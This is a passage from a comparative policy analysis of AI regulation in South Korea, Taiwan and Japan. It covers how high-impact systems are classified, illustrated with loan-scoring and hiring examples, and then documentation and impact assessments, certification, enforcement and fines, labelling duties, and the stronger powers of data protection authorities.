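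Under the guidelines, one company can be a developer, a provider and a business user at once. The guidelines also recognise people who do not use AI in a business but may benefit or suffer from it. This category makes a rejected applicant easier to classify than in South Korea, but it gives the applicant no enforceable right.

Japan's AI Promotion Act doesn't sort systems into legal risk categories, so companies never have to argue that a system falls just below one. Ministries can also add advice on a new type of system without first classifying it. But two banks using the same model can reach different conclusions about its risk, and neither would be wrong under the Act. An outsider who thinks a bank was careless has no official classification to cite.

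### A bank that scores its own applicants

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to score new applicants. A loan officer looks at each score and decides whether to lend, and customers never use the software.

In South Korea, the first step is easy because the statute names loan screening. The second depends largely on how much the officer relies on the score. The system is probably high-impact if low scores lead to refusals almost automatically, but the bank can argue that it isn't if the officer examines each application and often departs from the score.

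Another problem, Kang's main example at the November seminar, is that the act applies to businesses that "provide" AI or products and services based on it. The bank could say that it provides a loan and only uses the AI internally. It would then be neither a developer nor a business using somebody else's AI in the sense of the act, and would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Applicants who don't know this can hardly challenge the assessment. ZDNet Korea reports that Kang described such an exemption as out of step with reality. Kang did not claim that the law exempts the bank, but asked for a clearer definition to rule out that reading.

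MSIT's guideline supports the bank's argument, because the ministry does not count a company that only uses AI in its own work as an operator. If the bank had bought the model, the seller would have duties, but a bank that builds its own has no seller, so on this reading nobody has to manage the risk. Banks could avoid the act by building a tool in-house instead of buying the same one.

There are good arguments against that reading. The National Assembly named loan screening in the statute, so it would be odd to leave out lenders that screen loans with their own models. Eichen writes that a company has both roles if it develops a model and uses it to serve end users. The duty to give notice also appears to apply when a high-impact system works in the background of a service. The Federation of Korean Industries evidently fears this wider reading, since it complained in October that internal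 AI faces the same rules as AI for customers.

However, Eichen also mentions an exclusion for internal use in experiments, tests or for "reference purposes". A bank could say that its officers consult the score only for reference. Whether the exclusion applies would again depend on how much influence the score really has, which the second step was meant to settle.

In comments to MSIT on the draft decree, the American technology association CCIA (2025) called the act's term for AI businesses too broad and inconsistent, and asked for separate duties for developers and deployers. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who finally receives a product or service, not companies that build AI into their own services.

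South Korea's financial regulators already had a better test in the *금융분야 AI 운영 가이드라인* (2021), a guideline for companies that used AI directly or indirectly to provide financial services. It excluded uses that don't affect customers, such as managing staff. Under that test, a bank's scoring model is covered whether or not the bank "provides" it, because the score affects the customer. In June 2026, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) completely revised the guideline, and the Financial Supervisory Service introduced a risk management framework for AI. *금융지주 AI 활용 확대* (임, 2026) reports that the revised guideline and the framework both recommend that boards check how well internal controls on AI work. Because these are recommendations, they reduce the gap in the AI Basic Act but don't close it. The FSC (2023) also set up a system to verify AI scoring models, but it examines credit bureaus,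 which sell scores to lenders, and not banks' own models.

Data protection law helps some applicants. Since March 2024, people in South Korea have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation, according to a client newsletter from the law firm Hwawoo. But the bank in the example has a loan officer, so its decisions are not fully automated. The officer's involvement may also keep the model out of the high-impact category. An applicant could lose both protections because of a review that takes a few seconds, unless the authorities look closely at what the officer does.

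In Taiwan, the financial regulator would assess loan scoring as a use of AI, regardless of who built the model. It would likely find the use high-risk, because MODA's examples of serious harm include refusing someone a credit rating with no explanation or means of appeal, and excluding particular groups from basic financial services. Until the regulator makes that finding and writes rules, the framework changes nothing for the bank or its applicants.

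A Japanese bank would be both a developer and a business user under the guidelines. It should take more care with loan scoring than with an internal chatbot, because wrongly refusing a loan can do real damage. But the bank itself decides how much care is needed, and the AI Promotion Act gives loan applicants no way to contest that decision.

| | Who classifies the model | Does it matter that the bank built it? | What the applicant can rely on now |
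|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | The bank, with confirmation from MSIT on request | Possibly, because of the word "provide" | Notice, if the bank counts as an operator; data protection rights against fully automated decisions |
| **Taiwan** | The financial regulator | No | Existing law |
| **Japan** | Nobody; the bank judges the risk | No | Existing law and the bank's voluntary measures |

### Two hiring tools

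Lee Keun-woo compares two tools used in hiring, which is a listed area. One corrects typing errors in CVs, and the other scores and ranks applicants. Only the second is likely to pass the test of significance, because it in effect decides who is rejected, while the first merely assists the recruiter.

Taiwan's method should lead to the same result. MODA gives systematic discrimination in recruitment as an example of serious harm to fundamental rights, and a spelling checker is very unlikely to cause such harm. A Japanese employer following the guidelines would also take more precautions with the ranking tool than with the spelling checker. The three systems differ much less on clear cases like these than their legal forms suggest.

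A tool can move from one risk category to another without any change to its code. If recruiters start using a spelling checker to reject applicants whose CVs contain more than five errors, it becomes a selection tool, and the seller may never hear about it.

The Korean procedure has a serious weakness. Under MSIT's reading, the seller must classify a tool before offering it, but the degree of human involvement depends on what the customer does later. One employer may interview half of the low-ranked applicants, while another may never open their applications. The seller can treat every ranking tool as high-impact, or require proper human review in the contract and hope that customers comply. A Taiwanese regulator has less trouble with this because it assesses how the industry already uses a tool and repeats the assessment.

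### Who pays for unclear categories

Companies bear the burden first, through legal fees and delays. An operator may have to document its finding that a system is not high-impact and wait for MSIT's reply, and a court could still disagree. Large companies can handle this more easily than start-ups. ZDNet Korea reports that some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that fall outside the high-impact category but could still harm consumers. That is prudent, though it would mean doing work the statute does not require.

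The American think tank ITIF argues in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025) that designating AI as high-impact is likely to add paperwork rather than accountability. According to 임's report, Seo Jeong-ho of the Korea Institute of Finance warns that complicated checks at banks delay new services and drive employees to outside AI tools that their employer has not approved, which can leak customer data. Both arguments concern strict procedures in general, but unclear categories make the problem worse because a careful company then goes through those procedures for systems that may not need them.

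If a bank wrongly decides that its model is not high-impact, the people it rejects may never learn that a model was involved. They cannot complain about the classification, and counts of compliance costs leave out their loss. With fines on hold, a Korean company risks little by wrongly answering "no", while wrongly answering "yes" creates work immediately. Companies that are unsure therefore have a reason to choose "no", and applicants bear most of the harm when that choice is wrong.

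In Taiwan, regulators do the initial risk classification, so companies don't have to classify their own systems. But companies designing products now cannot know which warnings or permits they will need in 2028. Japanese companies face the least uncertainty about their legal duties, but people harmed by AI there also have the least legal protection.

### One list or many regulators

One argument for leaving classification to sector regulators is that they already know their sectors. A financial supervisor can inspect a bank's records to see how often loan officers overrule the model, and it knows which existing rules cover the risk. South Korea accepts part of this argument by tying the status of medical devices to a specialised law. The 2021 financial guideline is another good example, because officials who dealt with banks every day based its test on the effect on customers rather than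 on whether the bank provides its AI to anyone.

Seo would leave even more to the companies. Authorities would set principles such as fairness and transparency, companies would design controls to suit each model, and no company would face a penalty merely for departing from a guideline. In return, each company would name the person responsible at every stage of a model's life. This could work for banks, which already have a supervisor with strong powers, but it suits recruiters poorly because they generally have no such supervisor.

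Hiring is also the best argument for a single list, because employers in every industry use the same software, and a shipyard and a supermarket shouldn't face different rules for the same ranking tool. Regulators may be slow, or too close to the industry they supervise. Five months after MODA published its method, Taiwan had no sector rule. A list in a statute applies to everybody from one date, and the legislature has to defend it in public. A rejected loan applicant can read the list and see that it covers loan screening, which is much harder with guidelines from several ministries.

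A list alone does not settle every case. South Korea also needed a second test, a guideline with separate criteria for different areas, and a procedure for doubtful cases. A longer list would have solved the problem of insurance, but it would not have settled what to do when a loan officer hardly looks at the application.

A combination seems best, in which the statute names the decisions that matter most to people, such as those on jobs and credit, and sector regulators say how much influence an AI system may have on those decisions before the stricter rules apply. The statute would also have to cover whoever makes the decision, even if they don't provide the AI to anyone. South Korea could do this by changing its definition of an operator, without changing the ten areas.

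## How compliance is documented, assessed and audited

Once a company or regulator has found an AI system risky enough for special rules, there are several ways to check that the company follows them. The company can record its precautions and assess how the system might affect people's rights. An outside body can test the system or certify the company, and a public authority can inspect the company. South Korea requires the records and lets the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) inspect companies, but only encourages the assessment and the outside test. The AI acts in Taiwan and Japan require none of these checks from private companies. None of the three acts requires an independent audit.

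| | South Korea | Taiwan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's own records** | Required for high-impact AI | Not required by the act | Encouraged in guidelines |
| **Self-run assessment** | Duty to make efforts, for high-impact AI | Required of public bodies that use AI, not of companies | Encouraged in guidelines |
| **Outside testing or certification** | Voluntary, with state support | Voluntary, with a public evaluation centre; regulators may demand audits if their own laws allow it | Voluntary |
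| **Inspection by an authority** | Possible, but rare during the grace period | Only under other laws | None under the act |

### What Korean operators must document

Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act gives operators of high-impact AI five duties, and the national AI committee can add more. The enforcement decree sets out what operators must publish. MSIT's guideline on operators' duties provides much of the practical detail.

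| Duty | What it involves | What the operator publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk management plan** | Finding, rating and treating risks throughout the system's life, with people responsible for this | Main points, such as policy and organisation |
| **Explanation of results** | The result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible | Main points of the plan for giving explanations |
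| **User protection** | Secure data, safe design, testing, monitoring, and ways to object and obtain redress | The protection measures |
| **Human oversight** | Rules on when a person steps in, and the means to stop the system | Name and contact details of the person in charge |
| **Documents** | Evidence of the measures taken, kept for five years | Nothing further |

A company can post this information on its website or at its premises, and may leave out trade secrets. MSIT advises companies worried about secrecy to focus on how they manage the system and protect users' rights, and to say less about technical specifications. A job applicant who looks up a hiring tool may therefore learn whom to contact but not how often the tool makes mistakes. Eichen notes that the company must give MSIT its full documentation only if the ministry asks.

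MSIT has tried to keep the work manageable for small companies. It provides a standard form called the "safety and trust document", a self-check list and a completed example for recruitment. Companies can adapt the form or refer to documents they already have. Existing staff can manage the risks alongside their other work, though MSIT recommends that they be independent of the development team. Human oversight requires somebody with the authority to step in at once when the system goes wrong, but not round-the-clock monitoring. Companies should explain a result in detail if it seriously affects a person's rights, while a general description of the system is enough for minor outputs.

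Often one company develops a system and another sells a service based on it. If the developer has already dealt with risk management, explanations and user protection, and the second company hasn't substantially changed the system, the decree treats the second company as having done so too. Eichen doubts this is a complete exemption and thinks the second company must build the developer's measures into its own procedures and add the risks of its particular service. The decree's wording seems more lenient. Either way, the second company remains responsible for human oversight and its own documents. It can ask the developer for the information it needs, but the developer only has to try to cooperate.

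A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model counts as a developer under the guideline, so it has to give an overview of training data it has probably never seen. The overview is required only as far as technically possible, which should help. For open-source models, MSIT suggests using the original developer's published documentation and testing the model from the outside, including by deliberately trying to make it fail.

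### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires operators to "endeavor" to assess how a high-impact AI product would affect people's basic rights before they offer it. The verb makes the duty very hard to enforce, since a company that has made a modest attempt can say it has complied. Shin & Kim write in their summary of the act that operators "may" carry out the assessment. In its guideline on impact assessments, MSIT presents the procedure as a way to get companies to find and correct problems themselves. The soft wording also fits Park's account of the act as a bargain.

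The act rewards providers that assess their products instead of penalizing those that don't. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to assessed products. This gives a company that sells software to state schools a good reason to carry out an assessment, but the reward means little to a bank that scores its own loan applicants, because it sells nothing to the state.

An assessment has seven parts under the decree:

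- the people or groups affected
- the basic rights at stake
- the social and economic effects on those rights
- how people use the system
- the indicators and method behind the findings
- how to prevent harm, reduce it and make up for losses
- a plan for any improvements needed

The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives examples of each part. The example of an effect on rights is an employer discriminating against job applicants because of their gender. The examples for the improvement plan are a customer response centre and guidance on a website, neither of which would make a biased hiring tool fairer.

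The guideline's method is more demanding than these examples suggest. The company first describes how the system works, without judging it. It then imagines situations, including unlikely ones, in which the system could harm someone, and links each to a constitutional right. In one of MSIT's scenarios, a hospital system trained on biased records treats homelessness as a factor in deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Because of a social prejudice, it recommends an alcohol programme, and the patient is treated too late. The patient is harmed directly, but MSIT also wants the company to consider other vulnerable patients, relatives, and medical staff whose judgement the system distorts.

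The assessment also covers people whom the act otherwise leaves out. In another of MSIT's examples, a company sells software for marking pupils' essays. The school and its teachers are the users, but the company is supposed to examine the effect on the pupils.

The company itself judges how likely each scenario is, and can set aside those it considers unrealistic. Hiring an outside expert is optional. The company should repeat the assessment after a major change to the product, though this too is only a recommendation. For products already on the market when the act took effect, MSIT lets the company decide whether an assessment is necessary.

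The decree does not require companies to report their assessments to MSIT, so even the ministry may not know how many exist. It also does not create a central register of the information that companies must publish under Article 34, so anyone counting those publications would have to search individual websites and perhaps visit offices. The law firms' accounts of the act's first months give no figures for assessments, certificates or published plans.

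### Certificates and international standards

Article 30 of the Korean act concerns "support for verification and certification", in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of its title. Verification means a body checks a system or a company against set criteria, and certification means it issues a document confirming the result. Companies choose whether to take part. In November 2025 MSIT planned to seek funding to help them pay for verification, certification and impact assessments.

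MSIT's guideline on operators' duties comes closest to an audit requirement. It recommends that companies above "a certain size" have an independent internal unit evaluate their work, or obtain verification or certification from an outside body. Since either is enough, even a large company can follow this advice without ever letting an outsider examine its system.

The best-known international standard for managing AI within an organisation is ISO/IEC 42001. It sets out how to do so, including policies, responsibilities and the treatment of risks, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. The certificate confirms that the company has a suitable management system, but a certified company could still have a model that treats men and women unequally. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing the impact of individual AI systems.

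Following either standard does not automatically prove that a company complies with Korean law. MSIT accepts work done under either standard, or a fundamental rights assessment under the EU's AI Act, as reference material for the impact assessment, and will decide the conditions for formal recognition in stages. Eichen goes slightly further, writing that companies may use such documents to satisfy the requirement, but notes that MSIT is still working on the recognition procedures. Until those exist, the ministry's more cautious wording is the safer guide.

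The rules for Article 34 are stricter. Equivalent measures under a sector law can count as compliance, but an international standard is not a law. A certified company will probably have already written much of what it needs for its Korean file, but it would still have to meet other requirements, such as publishing the name of the person in charge and keeping its evidence for five years.

MSIT drew on three documents for the Korean guideline, namely the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework from the American standards institute NIST, and a development guide from the Korean standards body TTA. The guideline matches each Korean duty to passages in these documents, so a company that already follows one of them can see what it still has to do. The questions in the TTA guide include whether the developer has prepared defences against attacks on the model and whether the system alerts its operator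 when something goes wrong.

Public buyers in South Korea also have to distinguish between two preferences. Article 35 favours products with an impact assessment, while the amendments of July 2026 favour AI products in general. Under the draft decree for those amendments, as Shin & Kim describe it, an industry association confirms that a product really uses AI. That confirmation helps a company sell to the state but provides no information about the product's safety.

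### Taiwan's evaluation centre

Taiwan began offering AI evaluations before it had rules that could require them, and companies have no duty to submit their products. An agency of the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) set up an evaluation system for AI products, with accompanying guidelines. The ministry's AI Evaluation Center develops testing tools and works with other government departments to evaluate different kinds of AI, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Part of the purpose is to help Taiwanese products meet international standards and sell abroad.

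A good test result could still help a company in court. Under Taiwan's Consumer Protection Act, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by its product unless it proves that the product met the technical and professional standards of reasonably expected safety when it came onto the market. Chambers applies this rule to a self-driving car that injures someone. The manufacturer could present a report from the evaluation centre as evidence, but the court would decide whether the car was safe enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably carry less weight because it concerns the company's management rather than the car.

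In practice, Taiwan's public bodies need to write down their Article 19 risk assessments and internal rules, but the article prescribes no form, minimum retention period or outside review. One agency could therefore assess each of its AI systems in detail while another covers all of its systems in a single page.

Regulators also have to document the risks in the industries they supervise. In May 2026, before MODA published its risk framework, Chambers reported that the ministry planned to give regulators checklists for this. MODA had begun talks with the labour, health and education ministries and the financial regulator, which were to use the checklists first. The checklists cover uses of AI across an industry, so a completed one would not show whether a particular hospital or bank has taken proper precautions.

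Financial companies in Taiwan already have more specific advice. The financial regulator issued guidelines on their use of AI in June 2024 and encouraged industry associations to include the main points in their own rules. Companies whose association has no such rules should follow the regulator's guidelines directly. Like the Japanese guidelines, these are administrative guidance and create no legal duty to obtain a certificate or an audit.

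### Japan's self-checks

Japan's voluntary AI Business Guidelines come with a checklist and a worksheet. A business uses the checklist to see whether it has covered the main principles, and the worksheet to decide how to act on them in its own case. The business does not have to send its answers to a ministry.

Under the separate government guideline of December 2025, companies should set up procedures for identifying and treating risks, with senior managers closely involved. They should also train staff, prepare for failures of their AI systems and, within reasonable limits, explain the sources of training data and the reasons for outputs. The guideline is voluntary, so Monolith Law Office's *AI National Strategy Takes Off* goes too far when it says companies are "required" to take several of these measures, though its wording may reflect how a careful company's lawyers will treat the guideline.

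In February 2026, Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) published a draft manual, *CAIO 設置・AI ガバナンス実務マニュアル(案)*, on appointing a chief AI officer and organising AI governance. The manual can help a company run its checks properly, but it doesn't give outsiders any right to see the results.

A Japanese company that wants to show it follows the guidelines can publish its policies or give customers its completed checklist. It can also obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which, unlike those documents, involves an outside auditor. The certificate may help the company win a contract, but it cannot prove compliance with the AI Promotion Act in any useful sense, because the act sets no technical or organisational requirements for companies.

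### Paperwork and the behaviour of systems

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes replacing what it calls the Korean act's "box-ticking paperwork" with performance standards. The authorities would design tests of whether AI systems achieve the intended outcomes. A regulator could, for example, test whether a hiring tool gives equally qualified men and women similar scores, instead of asking whether its seller has a policy on discrimination.

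The criticism is only partly fair to the current rules. To protect users under MSIT's guidelines, developers should test the system under a range of risky conditions and build in an emergency stop. Companies that offer the system to users should test it again where it will operate, and collect complaints. A company that does all this will learn a good deal about how its system behaves.

Records also help investigators work out what went wrong. If a hiring tool turns out to have rejected women unfairly for three years, investigators will need to know which version the company sold, what tests it ran and who approved the results. A single test before launch wouldn't answer those questions, and it would miss problems that appear only when customers start using the tool in new ways. Performance tests are also hard to design for some uses. Engineers can measure how often a medical system overlooks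 a tumour, but people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair, and a regulator would have to settle that before setting a pass mark.

Even so, ITIF has a point about how little outsiders can check. The company chooses its own tests and decides what result is good enough. The decree's list of items to publish doesn't mention test results, and the ministry will rarely ask for the file during the grace period. A company could meet its formal duties with well-written plans for a system that works badly, and its customers might not notice.

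MSIT could improve this while keeping its existing forms. For uses where a reasonable measure exists, it could specify which tests the file should include and have companies publish the main results. A seller of hiring software might report how scores differ between men and women, and a hospital supplier how often its system misses a serious illness. Buyers could then compare products, and inspectors could check the reported figures against the system itself.

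## How the acts are enforced, and what companies do before fines begin

Of the three acts, only South Korea's lets an authority order a company to change an AI product and fine it for refusing. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) has promised not to use those powers until at least late January 2027, except in extreme cases. Japan's government can advise a company and perhaps name it publicly. In Taiwan, any sanction has to come from another law.

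### From complaint to fine in South Korea

Under Article 40 of the AI Basic Act, MSIT can open a fact-finding investigation when it discovers or suspects a breach, or receives a report or complaint about one. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists three subjects it can investigate: labels on AI output, the safety of the most advanced systems, and the management of high-impact AI. If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that disobeys the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won.

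MSIT can fine a company without a prior order for only two breaches.

| Duty | Article | What a breach leads to |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI** | 31(1) | Fine |
| **Label AI output, including deepfakes** | 31(2) and (3) | Order; fine if the company disobeys |
| **Take safety measures for the most advanced systems** | 32 | Order; fine if the company disobeys |
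| **Manage the risks of high-impact AI** | 34 | Order; fine if the company disobeys |
| **Make efforts to assess the impact on basic rights** | 35 | No fine |
| **Appoint a domestic representative (larger foreign companies)** | 36 | Fine |

Law firms and analysts don't all list the same grounds for a fine. Shin & Kim gives three: failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds refusing a government inspection, which neither of Shin & Kim's summaries includes. Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, counts four grounds, one of which is the leaking of sensitive information by members of the AI committee. That ground doesn't concern companies, so Lee's count is compatible with Shin & Kim's.

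It is a little odd that MSIT can fine a company at once for failing to give advance notice, while a company that releases an unlabelled deepfake gets a chance to correct the breach before it is fined. Advance notice is one of the easiest duties in the act, since a company can give it with a sentence in its terms of use.

The fines are also small for big companies. For a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of revenue. Lee doubts that this would matter much to most medium-sized or large firms, and contrasts it with the EU's maximum of 35 million euros.

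Start-ups worried more about the investigation. At a meeting with MSIT in April 2025, one founder or manager said that a malicious complaint would force a young company without a legal team to divert staff and time, and that this alone could destroy it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. In response, the ministry's draft decree let officials skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence, or if somebody had complained for an improper purpose, such as personal gain or obstructing officials. Asia Business Daily later reported that MSIT had based the standards for both exceptions on existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions. The exception for malicious complaints addresses the start-ups' concern fairly well. The exception for sufficient evidence may not help a company at all, since the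 ministry can presumably go straight to an order.

### The representative of a foreign company

MSIT cannot easily investigate a company that has no office in South Korea. Article 36 therefore requires larger foreign operators to appoint a representative there. The duty applies to a company that reaches one of the decree's thresholds (1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won from AI services or a million Korean users a day), or that MSIT has already fined for disobeying an order.

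The representative submits the results of safety measures for the most advanced systems, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the company's work on high-impact AI. A law firm based in South Korea can serve as the representative.

One test for whether a foreign company needs a local representative changed between the draft and the final decree. Under the Ministry of Science and ICT's November 2025 draft, a company of any size needed one once the ministry had asked it for data about an incident involving its AI service. According to the International Trade Administration, the final version requires one only after the company has been fined for disobeying an order. To make a small foreign company appoint a representative, the ministry must now investigate it, issue an order and impose a fine, all without a local contact. It can hardly do this while it is holding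 back investigations and fines.

The American think tank ITIF wants to abolish the tests based on revenue and users, and to base stricter oversight of foreign firms on the risk of the system. ITIF has a point, because a small foreign seller of hiring software could affect many applicants and still fall below every threshold. But operators have struggled all year to work out whether a system is high-impact, whereas a company can find its revenue in its accounts. A rule based on risk would add that uncertainty to a duty that is now fairly clear.

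### What the grace period covers

Accounts of the grace period differ mainly because MSIT changed its position. In November 2025 the ministry promised to hold back only fines, and was still collecting opinions on how to do so. On 21 January 2026, the day before the act took effect, it promised to hold back investigations too. The MLex article *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) summarises the official statement as covering both fines and investigations. Cooley, writing six days later, still described a one-year grace period for fines alone.

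The exception for deaths and human rights violations also covers damage to the country, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

The ministry's statements are less clear about whether the grace period also covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim count the orders as part of the investigations that MSIT is holding back. This is right in practice, because an order normally follows an investigation and MSIT will conduct very few. After a fatal accident, however, MSIT could investigate and order a company to suspend its service. It might also fine the company, since the International Trade Administration reads the exception as applying to both investigations and fines.

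MSIT can make this promise because Article 40 allows it to investigate but does not require it to. The grace period is not in the act, so the ministry can extend it with another announcement.

In July 2026, Lee treated an extension of the grace period beyond January 2027 as an open question and argued against it. Lee preferred that MSIT phase in enforcement, as the EU has done, and that the Assembly raise the fines. By early December, with about seven weeks left, the ministry did not appear to have announced a decision. It has a reason to delay fines, because it is drafting amendments to the duties they would enforce. Since it promised "at least" a year, it can also let the period run on without formally extending it, but companies cannot safely plan on that.

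### The labelling duty and a film star made younger

Labels have caused the most confusion. Article 31 requires advance notice and labels on generated output, and it sets a stricter duty for deepfakes. If output is hard to distinguish from reality, operators must make its origin clear, taking into account the age and physical abilities of the main users.

MSIT's guideline treats output that stays inside a service differently from output that leaves it. A chatbot can show a notice at the start of the conversation or a permanent logo. A tool that helps people write documents needs a logo and a notice before use, but no mark on each text. Once somebody downloads or shares the output, the file itself needs a mark. For ordinary output, this mark can be visible or audible. It can also be one that only machines can read, such as metadata, if the user gets at least one notice. A deepfake needs a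 mark that people can perceive, and a video normally has to show it throughout.

Shin & Kim apply these rules to software that makes actors look younger. A developer builds the software, a start-up offers it to film studios as a service, a studio uses it in a film, and a streaming platform shows the film to subscribers. On MSIT's reading of the act, the developer and the start-up are operators, and the studio is a user. The start-up therefore has to inform the studio, which already knows about the effect because it ordered it. Neither the studio nor the platform has to label anything, so nobody has to inform the audience.

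The start-up must also work out what type of label the clip needs. A younger face that looks real is probably a deepfake under Article 31, so the clip would need a visible mark throughout, which no studio would accept. For artistic or creative works, the act allows the notice to appear at a different time from the scene, or in a form that viewers don't see. But the start-up needs to know how the studio will use the clip, because the same face in an advertisement for skin cream might not count as art.

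Start-ups at the April 2025 meeting also feared being liable if a studio removed their mark. Shin & Kim point out that the AI Basic Act gives the authorities a basis for penalising only operators for removing a mark. A start-up that keeps a copy of the labelled file can probably defend itself, and its contract can require the studio to leave the mark in place, but if the studio removes it anyway, viewers still see no label. A bill to amend the law on information networks would impose labelling duties on those who publish advertisements, which would help with the skin cream but not with the film.

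People in the industry also disagree about who should do the labelling. The start-ups at the meeting wanted the service provider closest to the audience to do it. In September 2026, an unnamed legal expert told the Korean newspaper Electronic Times that it would be more efficient for AI model developers to do it, because they have the technical means to embed invisible marks (*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 2026). Existing explanations don't settle the matter, because MSIT assigns the duty to the operator that provides the service directly, according to Digital Today, while Shin & Kim's example has both the developer and the start-up complying.

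The newspaper also reports complaints that invisible marks are of little practical use, because companies that choose them must still add a text or spoken notice. The requirement makes sense for a person who downloads a picture for private use. But when the customer is a studio, the start-up can meet it by showing the studio one message at download, which the audience never sees.

The bill 안 describes, which divides the work between developers and service companies, would at least end the argument between them. The bill to exempt simple editing would not help here, because making an actor look thirty years younger is not simple editing. For the audience to be informed, the Assembly would have to require the studio or the platform to tell them.

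### How companies have prepared

In December 2025, the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 South Korean AI start-ups, and 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply. The decree was still a draft, so they had no final text to prepare for. Start-ups also had an interest in appearing unprepared, since many in the industry were asking for more time. The survey is good evidence that small companies felt unprepared just before the act took effect, but it does not measure what they have done since.

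The support desk that the Korea Software Industry Association runs for MSIT provides more recent evidence. It offers anonymous advice and keeps its consultations confidential. By late September 2026 it had received 461 enquiries online:

| Subject | Enquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency, including labels** | 212 | 46% |
| **Whether a system is high-impact** | 117 | 25% |
| **Everything else** | 132 | 29% |

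Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Electronic Times that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant effect" in the definition of high-impact AI. Sun wants the criteria set out in the statute or another binding legal instrument rather than in a ministry notice, so that companies can predict the result.

These figures show that some companies are trying to follow the act without the threat of a fine, but not how many. An average of fewer than 60 online enquiries a month is low for a law that covers every business offering a product with generative AI. A company that has decided to ignore the act has no reason to contact the desk, and neither does one whose lawyers have already answered its questions.

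Much of the information on changes inside companies comes from law firms, which describe what their clients should do. Lee Kwang-wook, a partner at the firm Hwawoo, advises companies to start with an "AI map", a list of every AI system they use, including tools that employees use without telling anyone. The map records each system's supplier, purpose, data and effect on decisions. An online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer chatbot would discover that it is an operator. An office whose staff summarise internal documents with AI would not become an operator just by doing so, though it could still leak trade secrets or personal data.

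Shin & Kim recommend naming the department responsible for AI, writing internal rules and preparing standard contracts for outside suppliers. They also suggest combining notices. For example, if customers upload photographs for an AI to alter, one screen could show both the AI label and the information that data protection law requires. The International Trade Administration recommends that American companies provide notices in Korean and check the rules before launch.

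This is sensible advice, but the firms giving it also sell help with following it. Apart from reports such as ZDNet Korea's on "medium-risk" tiers, little has been published on what companies have changed, and there seem to be no figures on how many services carry labels or how many suppliers have rewritten their contracts.

### Advice in Japan, sector laws in Taiwan

The AI Promotion Act gives Japan's government very little power to investigate companies. In Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), Article 25 allows the AI headquarters to "ask for necessary cooperation" from people outside government when it finds this particularly necessary, but a business that refuses faces no penalty. After studying a case of harm, the government can only provide guidance, advice and information under Article 16.

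The law firm guide from Chambers states that the government may disclose the name of a company that violates its obligations when it considers this necessary. Article 16 does not expressly grant this power, so the basis can only be its general wording, which allows the government to provide information or "take other necessary measures". That wording fits quite well with naming a company to warn its customers. It would be harder to justify naming a company as punishment for ignoring advice, because Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat anyone unfavourably for declining to follow administrative guidance.

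In January 2026, users of the social network X could use the image tool of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. This is the kind of case Article 16 describes. Under the act, the Japanese government could study what had happened, advise the company to block such requests and warn the public, but it could not order the company to switch the tool off. Chambers gives no example of a company that the government has advised or named under Article 16, so it remains uncertain how the power works in practice.

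South Korea's AI Basic Act would not have done much more for the people in the pictures. Lee writes that it would only have required a watermark and allowed a fine of up to 30 million won for leaving it out. This overstates what the act could do, since MSIT would first have to order xAI to add the watermark. The country's criminal law is far stricter. Anyone who makes a sexual deepfake intending to distribute it can go to prison for up to five years, and watching one has also been a crime since 2024.

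Taiwan relies entirely on other laws for enforcement. The AI Fundamental Act names no investigating authority, so an official who discovers a harmful AI system has to find a breach of another law. Labour authorities can act under the Employment Service Act if a hiring tool discriminates, and the Personal Data Protection Act applies if a hospital's system leaks patient data. Companies have had to obey these authorities for years, which is an advantage. But when a practice breaks no existing rule, such as passing off an unlabelled chatbot as human, the authorities may have nothing to enforce until a sector regulator acts.

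### The stronger powers of data protection authorities

In all three places, a careless AI company risks heavier penalties under personal data law than under the AI act. A 2023 reform allowed South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission to fine companies up to 3 per cent of total revenue. In August 2025 it fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a data breach, roughly 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. Japan's data protection commission can issue binding orders, and companies that disobey them face fines of up to 100 million yen. Taiwan can fine a company up to NT$15 million for serious failures to protect personal data.

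These powers support the privacy lawyer Min's view that effective oversight of AI in South Korea will have to come from data protection law. The argument is strong for loan scoring and hiring, because these systems cannot work without personal data. It also fits the Grok images, which showed real, identifiable people. Data protection law is much less useful against an invented news video or a faulty system at a water plant, and a data protection authority is not the obvious body to judge whether a power company tests its AI properly.

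A company may also receive two sets of instructions about the same product, one from MSIT and one from the data protection commission. Before the AI Basic Act took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum identified coordination between the two authorities as a challenge. While MSIT holds back its investigations, it makes sense for a company that has to choose to deal with the commission's demands first.

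### Guidance without fines

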